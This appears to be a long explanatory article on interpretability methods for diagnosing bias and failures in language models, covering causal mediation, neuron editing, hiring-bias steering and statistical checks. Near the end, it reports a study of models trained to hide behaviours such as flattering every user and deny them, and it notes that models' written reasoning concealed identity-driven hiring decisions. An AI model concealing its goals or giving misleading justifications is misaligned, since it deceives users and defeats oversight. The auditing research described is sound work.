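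A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* describes using Monitor on another familiar error, in which Llama had counted no rs in "berry". The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly counted two. This is one answer to one question, with no comparison against random neurons, so the evidence is only as strong as the first Bible-verse result was before Transluce ran its 1,280 comparisons.

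## Looking for bias inside the model

Paired prompts can show that a model responds differently to two people. Researchers can then find which parts of the model contribute to the difference by patching activations from one prompt into the other. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this way of tracing bias and tested it mainly on GPT-2.

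The reasoning comes from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. A researcher then wants to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin, and the model's prediction corresponds to the patient's outcome.

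### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues measured bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. A ratio of 1 means no preference. They then replaced the profession with a word that specifies the person's gender.

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
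| "The man said that" | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Not all of this effect is bias, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. Even if GPT-2 had given both pronouns the same probability after "nurse", the total effect would have been 13.1 / 1 − 1, or 12.1. The two parts are easier to separate with logarithms. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the logit of "he" relative to "she" by about 4.5. The first 2.0 of that offsets the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", and the rest is its preference for "he" after "man".

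To measure what one neuron contributes, the researchers make two more runs. They measure the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". They measure the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to its value for "man". The last two ratios in the table below are invented.

| Word in the prompt | Neuron's value comes from | Ratio | Effect |
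|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | "nurse" | 0.14 | Starting point |
| "man" | "man" | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| "man" | "nurse" | 8.7 | Direct: 61.1 |
| "nurse" | "man" | 0.21 | Indirect: 0.5 |

The neuron changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5 in both swaps, but the direct and indirect effects add up to only 61.6, short of the total effect of 92.6, because proportional changes multiply. Dividing 0.5 by 92.6 would therefore badly understate the neuron's share. On the logarithmic scale, the neuron accounts for 0.41 of the total 4.5, or about 9 per cent.

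### Where GPT-2 carries the effect

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence openings with 169 professions and swapped values between two prompts at the profession word. They use "neuron" for each number in the hidden state, not for a feed-forward unit. In GPT-2 small, swapping the top 4 per cent of these numbers had as much effect as swapping all of them. Of that 4 per cent, 57 per cent were in the embedding or the first layer. The small share needed is more informative than the early concentration, which is expected because the two prompts differ only in that word's embedding and every later difference starts there.

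The individual effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while swapping everything together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. But multiplication alone could produce a gap this large. For example, if ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their individual effects add up to 6, but their joint effect is about 109. Vig and colleagues also report that their results hold under other measures of bias.

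To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences from Winobias, a test of how models link pronouns to people. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the pronoun refers to the nurse if the sentence continues "was caring" and to the farmer if it continues "was screaming". The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the shift in the continuations' relative probabilities passed through each head's attention from the pronoun. A search found ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that together matched the effect of all 144. The first six it selected were in layers 4 and 5, counting from zero. In the nurse example, one head in layer 5 attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, and one in layer 4 attended to the other person.

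These heads may matter less across ordinary sentences, because the team removed examples before the main analysis if their total effect was negative or in the smallest quarter of positive effects. For GPT-2 small, the 87 Winobias examples that remained had an average effect of 0.249, compared with 0.115 for all 160.

The total effects below show how sensitivity varied with model size. Winogender is another pronoun test, and the figures for both pronoun tests use the filtered examples.

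| Model | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small with random weights | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 130.86 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 115.95 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.86 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The random model's small effects indicate that the sensitivity comes from training. On the pronoun tests, sensitivity mostly grows with model size and then levels off. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. Larger models may also be better overall at linking pronouns to people, which would raise these scores too. On the professions, only GPT-2 XL stands out, and the measure can't distinguish a stronger stereotype about nurses from a better understanding of the word "man".

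### A high score on "nurse"

If GPT-2 writes "she" after "The nurse said that" or "The actress said that", a contrastive map against "he" will probably highlight "nurse" in the first case and "actress" in the second. Vig and colleagues used crowdworkers' ratings to separate words that are female by definition, such as "actress", from words that are female by stereotype, such as "nurse". The map's score indicates only that the model used the word. Whether that use was unfair depends on the standard the investigator has chosen.

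The inference is easier in tasks where a word about someone's social group should have no influence. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied models that label online comments as toxic or not. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. In each remaining comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the probability of the model's label changed. They checked whether this change correlated with the highest attribution score on any group word. These are some of the correlations for race.

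| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input, vector length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, signed average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients, vector length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed average | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Vector lengths, which Ecco also uses, did better here than signed averages, although Ding and Koehn had found signed sums better in their preliminary trial. The tasks differ. In bias detection, a group word that pushes a label in either direction indicates bias, so a method gains little from the sign and loses accuracy if it gets the sign wrong. Faithfulness scores did not predict which method would be better at finding bias. On BERT, the signed version of Integrated Gradients scored higher than the vector-length version on both faithfulness tests but was worse at finding bias.

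The best methods were good enough to narrow the search for biased predictions. The team flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the largest gradients on group words. Swapping the groups moved the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the rest by 0.09. The team also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, to judge which predictions relied on bias. Swapping the groups moved the 399 it picked by an average of 4.42 points and the others by 2.35.

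Attribution failed when the researchers used it to choose the fairest of several models. They debiased or prompted each model in different ways and ranked the resulting versions by their average attribution to group words. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping the group words in a few hundred validation comments. Swapping ranked the versions of the generative models perfectly. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how attributions behave, so scores may not be comparable between two models even when they are comparable within one.

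The swap is also simpler to run, because both approaches need a list of group words, and anyone with a list can swap the words directly. Attribution helps more when the list is incomplete. In one test, the researchers looked at attribution to only a few pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, and detection was hardly affected.

Little of this carries over to open-ended writing. A classifier makes one decision about a fixed text, while writing a story about a nurse takes hundreds of predictions, and the stereotype may lie in details that no list of group words covers. Once GPT-2 has written "she", maps of later words can attribute them to "she" instead of "nurse". The team had a similar problem with models that reason in writing before they answer, and excluded them because attribution went mostly to the reasoning instead of the comment. Their results therefore support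 using a map to examine one chosen word, such as the first gendered pronoun, more than using it to judge a whole passage.

### Gender neurons and their neighbours

Later studies looked for feed-forward neurons that could be edited to reduce bias. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) compared Llama-7B's predictions after two prompts. After "The nurse is a", "woman" ranked 15th and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", "man" ranked 4th and "woman" 189th.

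Yu and Ananiadou scored neurons by how much each raised the log-probability of the predicted word, then used the output table to see which tokens each neuron promotes. Neuron 3114 in layer 20 promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman" when its activation is positive, and "himself", "son" and "male" when it is negative. Its activation was 1.09 after "nurse" and −0.03 after "guard". They call these gender neurons. Some gender neurons in earlier layers respond to the profession word, and attention then carries the information to the end of the prompt.

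The same search found two neurons in layer 2 that respond to the token at the start of every input. They ranked among the ten most important for gender bias over 1,000 test cases, but they aren't specific to gender. Zeroing both neurons changed Llama-7B's answer to "3+5=" from 8 to 1 and cut its accuracy from 63.5 to 31.5 per cent in reading comprehension and from 51.9 to 7.5 per cent in arithmetic.

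Yu and Ananiadou therefore added two filters. They started with 150 candidate neurons, dropped those that mattered mainly at the start token, and switched off the others one at a time to measure the effect on both bias and arithmetic. They kept 50 for the final edit. The table compares this edit with fine-tuning on sentences that reverse the model's stereotypes, and with editing 50 neurons chosen by importance alone.

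| Llama-7B | StereoSet score (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Filtered neurons | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Importance alone | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

The filtered edit preserved the model's abilities but reduced bias only modestly. The model with the best StereoSet score could hardly do arithmetic, and the way that score works helps to explain why:

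score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one, and S is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A competent model with L = 92 and S = 68 scores 58.9. If damage lowers L to 70 but makes the model choose randomly between the stereotype and its opposite (S = 50), the score rises to 70. A better bias score after an edit is therefore hard to interpret without testing the model's other abilities.

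*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) covers gender-neutral language, such as singular "they", as well as feminine and masculine language. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sentences with each kind of wording and selected neurons that were clearly more active for one kind than for the other two. Most of these neurons were in the first few layers. The researchers then had the models rewrite sentences in a requested form. For a feminine rewrite, they left the feminine neurons on and switched off the masculine and neutral ones.

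This usually changed word counts only slightly. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, feminine terms' share of all words rose by 0.17 percentage points, while the share of masculine terms fell by 0.04 points and that of neutral terms by 0.09. The largest intended increase was 0.89 points, for feminine terms in Llama 3.1 8B. Requests for neutral wording often failed. Neutral terms increased in only one of four combinations of model and dataset, and in another they fell by 0.31 points.

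Human ratings were more favourable. One annotator judged that the edit raised the share of sampled outputs with the requested gender from 85.4 to 99.0 per cent, and the other from 86.9 to 94.4 per cent. One annotator found that the edited models preserved the meaning slightly more often than the unedited ones, while the other saw a drop from 93.4 to 85.9 per cent. The study provides stronger evidence about control over wording than about prejudice, because the prompt told the model which gender to write. A neuron that helps a model follow that instruction may not be the one that makes it assume a nurse is a woman.

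### Hiring decisions

Bias has a clearer meaning in hiring tests. The model is given the same résumé under two names and decides each time whether to offer an interview, so a consistent gap between groups violates equal treatment. Earlier studies had found that simply telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with short prompts and then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page.

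The gaps returned, though the prompt still included the instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also restricted interviews to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages on diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

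Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open models. They used a separate set of invented scenarios to find a direction for race and another for gender. At each layer, they took the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to length 1. If u is that direction and v is a hidden state, the product v · u measures how far the state lies towards one group. The edit moves every state to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

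new v = v − (v · u − b)u

If the averages along the gender direction were 7 for men and 5 for women, b would be 6, and a state at 6.8 would move to 6. Setting the value to 0 would also remove the difference, but it would move the state far from those the model normally produces. That may be why a version that zeroed these directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Applying the edit at every layer and token reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. It had little effect on two of the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Mistral Small 24B fell from 79.92 to 79.82 per cent and Gemma-2 27B from 75.67 to 75.19. The drops were larger for Gemma-3 27B, which lost 1.11 points, and Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.71.

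With realistic prompts, the edit also raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted for interview from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain the whole 13.5-point rise. If two groups are the same size and their acceptance rates differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one lifts the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made the model more likely to accept candidates from either group.

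The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one pair, both candidates had long careers in military computing. The model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that these skills were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

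A model's internal activations may reveal a risk of bias before its outputs do. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks scored sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the gap between "yes" and "no". Models with more race- or gender-related features among the highest-scoring ones tended to become more biased when the prompts were made realistic. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis.

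A larger audit suggests that the direction of bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

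These gaps are smaller than those in the 2025 study, but the prompts contained only basic facts about the job and no description of the company's culture. A model that passes under those conditions might still fail with a fuller prompt. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average gap. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent, which is five times its net gap. Some of those differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but the candidate's name still decided the outcome.

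### Removing a bias or hiding it

An edit can make a model pass a test without removing the bias. Suppose a hiring model gives extra credit both for a name common among Black Americans and for attendance at a historically Black college, and stores the two cues in different directions. If a researcher finds the name direction by comparing names and removes it, paired names will produce equal results, but the model will still give extra credit for the college. Gonen and Goldberg wrote in the title of a 2019 paper, cited in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), that debiasing methods "cover up systematic gender biases in word embeddings but do not remove ...".

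Karvonen and Marks tested a close version of this case by replacing the names on the résumés with membership of a college alumni group. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The edit reduced this gap as well, although it used directions from invented scenarios that didn't involve these colleges. It also worked with a different company's description. This is good evidence that the edit works beyond a single test, at least for the cues and decisions they tried. They don't claim to have removed every association with race or gender, and the edited model may still link nurses with women.

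Other attempts have generalised less well. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, who removed a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, and the edit worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

Debiasing a model can also make its remaining bias harder to detect. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for high attribution on group words, then tried to detect the remaining bias with attribution. Attention-based scores became much worse at this, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Erasure and most scores based on vector length still worked. After training a model against one kind of score, an investigator should therefore check it with another kind, or with paired prompts, which don't depend on attribution.

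An edit can also remove too much, because a model needs some information about gender to write correctly about a woman the text has already introduced. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) reports an edit that erased at least 99 per cent of a measured stereotype signal in each of ten layers. It also erased between 57 and 69 per cent of the factual gender signal, which it was meant to preserve. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) tries to limit such damage by subtracting only four directions from a head's output, since a head that responds to gendered pronouns may also help the model keep track of whom they refer to.

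In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) zeroed sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B and tested whether the model relied less on stereotypes about professions while still recognising the gender or race that a name suggests. Zeroing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes without harming recognition, but it made the model more biased about the level of education each profession needs. Features chosen by their correlation with the education labels worked better for that task, so a method that reduces one kind of bias has to be tested again on other kinds.

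## Judging whether a finding can be relied on

Retesting an edited model on other kinds of bias guards against only one mistake. An investigator who searches GPT-2's many neurons will find some that seem related to confusion by chance. Intervening on particular neurons can also mislead the investigator if intervening on any others would have changed the output too.

### Testing thousands of neurons at once

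Suppose an investigator tests whether each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons is more active on confused outputs than on good ones, with a significance threshold of 1 per cent. A neuron with no real link to confusion then has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If no neuron has a link, the expected number that pass is

36,864 × 0.01 ≈ 369.

If 500 neurons pass, roughly three-quarters of them may have passed by chance, and the list doesn't show which. Each additional definition of confusion or set of prompts adds 36,864 tests.

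Neuroscientists demonstrated in 2009 how an analysis can produce false positives. They showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model that had learned nothing because its weights were random. Some of the patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

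The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, a 1 per cent threshold becomes 0.00000027, which makes even one false positive unlikely but can exclude real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes it as widely used for exploratory work. It sorts the p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong) from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

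p at rank k ≤ k × α / m

where m is the number of tests and α is the acceptable share of false positives. Everything up to that rank passes. Say that ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other six above 0.2. An uncorrected 5 per cent threshold passes four of them and Bonferroni passes one. Benjamini–Hochberg passes three, because 0.012 is below 3 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.015 but 0.03 is above the next limit, 0.02.

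The procedure relies on independent tests, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, and neurons often rise and fall together. Shuffling avoids this assumption. The investigator reassigns the labels "confused" and "good" at random, repeats the whole search on the stored activations, and records the best neuron's score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real best score) / (B + 1).

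If 3 of 99 shuffles do so, p is 0.04.

### Testing on fresh prompts

Even a corrected search usually overstates how strong its findings are, because the top neuron's score is partly due to luck. With 50 confused and 50 good outputs, the best of 36,864 independent neurons with no link to confusion would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.74, then fall back to about 0.5 on new outputs. An investigator should therefore choose neurons and thresholds on one set of outputs and report the score from another.

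The outputs used to test a finding shouldn't resemble the ones it came from too closely. The "cryptographic keys" feature that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found would still have been linked with failure on new prompts about keys, but not on prompts about other objects. Holding out whole objects, names or sentence patterns is safer than splitting prompts at random. Checking the test set repeatedly also gradually turns it into discovery data. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) prevents this by running each sealed test set only once, under criteria registered in advance.

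In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) makes repetition part of the measurement. To find neurons in a code-writing model that respond to a "for" loop, Wilam compares prompts containing one with prompts in which "for" plays another role, such as a word in a comment. This removes the response to the word alone. Wilam then generates the prompts again with different surrounding code and checks how much the two lists of top neurons overlap. If each list holds 5 per cent of the neurons, random lists would share about 5 per cent of their members. Both sets of prompts use the same core examples, so the overlap measures only the effect of changing the surrounding code.

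### Comparing with random neurons

Zeroing neurons disturbs a model whether or not their labels are right, so an investigator needs to compare the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random neurons, as Transluce did for its Bible-verse neurons. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar changed the grammatical category of a model's next word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.6 per cent for disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer.

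Comparing a set of neurons with an equal number of random ones can make the test too easy to pass, because many random neurons are almost inactive and zeroing them does very little. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 26 sparse autoencoder features linked to self-correction against controls that were also matched on activation. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) took random neurons from the same layers and parts of the model, tried neurons with unusually large weights, and increased the number of random neurons to see how many would do comparable damage.

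A single random set of features may be unrepresentative. If random sets replace shuffles in the formula above, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 sets and 0.25 with three, the number used in the self-correction study. That study's evidence is stronger than a p-value of 0.25 suggests, because removing the chosen features greatly reduced self-correction, while removing the random ones did not reduce it at all.

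For a probe, the matching control is a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to recognise positive film reviews from each layer of BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of the model with random weights. As with the feature labels that Heap and colleagues scored, the words alone can produce a good result. (The later layers did show a growing advantage over the random copies, so the result doesn't prove that training added nothing.)

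The explanation method may itself work better for some groups than others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods on GPT-2 and four BERT-based models and found that explanation quality could differ by gender, even when the models were trained only on unbiased data. A difference between the maps for "Maria" and "David" therefore does not by itself show that the model treats them differently.

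### How many alarms are right

A detector can pass all these checks and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are confused, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the 950 good ones. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or 30 per cent, are right. It also misses 10 confused outputs. In general,

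share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of outputs that are confused (the base rate), s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of good outputs that it flags. The same detector performs very differently at other base rates.

| Confused outputs per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
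| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

The top row resembles the balanced test sets that Gao, Chen and colleagues used for H-Neurons. AUROC is the same at every base rate, so it doesn't reveal the difference. To learn the real base rate, people have to label a random sample of outputs, including ones the detector did not flag.

For half the alarms to be correct at the 5 per cent base rate, the detector could flag only about 4 per cent of the good outputs. Alternatively, a second detector could check the 135 flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 32 correct alarms and about 10 false ones would remain, so 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that both rely on uncertainty would do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

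### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

In most tests of explanations, people are told what to look for, but an investigator often doesn't know what is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this by planting faults in image classifiers. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that the model learned to rely on the tag. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85 per cent of the time.

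In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend for use) to 5 (definitely recommend). Only one of the two groups knew that a model might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad attribution map, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a user-specified concept. These are the median ratings.

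| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When participants had not been warned, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, only the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led these participants to clearly reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, and TCAV works only if someone thinks of the right concept to test.

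The maps also gave false positives. When a model that ignored the hospital tag received an X-ray with the tag, its maps still resembled a map highlighting only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 (identical images score 1, and random images score close to 0).

These results cover only images, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which scores explanation methods differently, argues that some methods may detect unknown faults. People can do better with text when they know what kind of fault to look for. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), crowdworkers who received a definition of bias used explanations to compare three text classifiers and could tell which were more biased.

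In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word coloured according to the model's uncertainty about it. This group agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for people who saw plain text, but was no more accurate (64.8 against 65.7 per cent). The colours came from token probabilities rather than attribution, but the result is still a reason to test whether a coloured map makes people more accurate, as well as whether they like it. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a tool that offers the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser. Its study of 61 non-experts tested what people learned rather than whether they found faults, and detected no difference in knowledge between its users and users of Transformer Explainer.

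Researchers now also run such tests with AI investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, and not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could question each model and then make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall. With one group of models, though, autoencoder features raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Two tools that used only text reached 15.

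Planted behaviours may differ from natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied natural behaviours in *Would this change your answer?* In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoder features, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The tools only read activations, so the result is not evidence against patching, which changes them.

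### What access each method needs

The choice of method also depends on what the model's developer makes available. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Resampling, rewording, paired prompts, semantic entropy by counting answers |
| Token probabilities | Entropy at one token, perplexity, the ratio of "she" to "he", attribution by deleting or replacing words |
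| Weights | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, the logit lens, probes, neuron inspection, ablation, patching |
| Training data and records | Searching for where the model learned an association |

GPT-2 allows everything in the first three rows. Users of a closed model get its text and sometimes its token probabilities. If the developer releases probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, an investigator can't calculate the full entropy, or compare "she" with "he" unless both are among them. Users can't access the model's gradients or activations. *TPA* (2025), for example, detects unsupported statements by dividing each token's probability among seven sources inside the model, so it can't run on closed models. An investigator can apply such a method to an open model, but the result is only a hypothesis about the closed one.

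*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least text access, because querying a system provides direct evidence of how it behaves. Earlier that year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that text access is not enough, since access to weights permits stronger attacks and closer study of the model. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A report that found no bias using text alone may have missed a cause that only a different prompt would trigger.

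### An order of work

Starting with the cheapest check often makes the costlier ones unnecessary.

1. **Repeat the output.** Sample the same prompt about 30 times, or read the probabilities directly. Stop if the failure never recurs and a rare failure would do little harm. Its true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.
2. **Change the prompt.** Reword it, or swap the name or attribute, and try the same change on other prompts. Stop if the aim was to show unequal treatment or find a wording that works, and the result holds. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full automated investigation of this kind at one to two dollars.
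3. **Compute a contrastive map.** This is worthwhile when the prompt is too long to test word by word. Replace the highlighted words and a few random ones. Stop if the highlighted words account for the failure, and discard the map if they matter no more than the random ones.
4. **Search the activations.** Correct for the number of tests and score the result on fresh outputs. Stop if it does no better than the text or token probabilities, unless the aim is to find a cause rather than build a detector.
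5. **Intervene.** Patch or zero the chosen neurons, and do the same to at least 20 matched random sets. Drop the explanation if the random sets have a similar effect, or if the model's other abilities fall along with the failure.
6. **Try the detector or edit on ordinary use.** Have people label both flagged and unflagged outputs at the real base rate. Stop if the false alarms take more time to check than the errors caught are worth.
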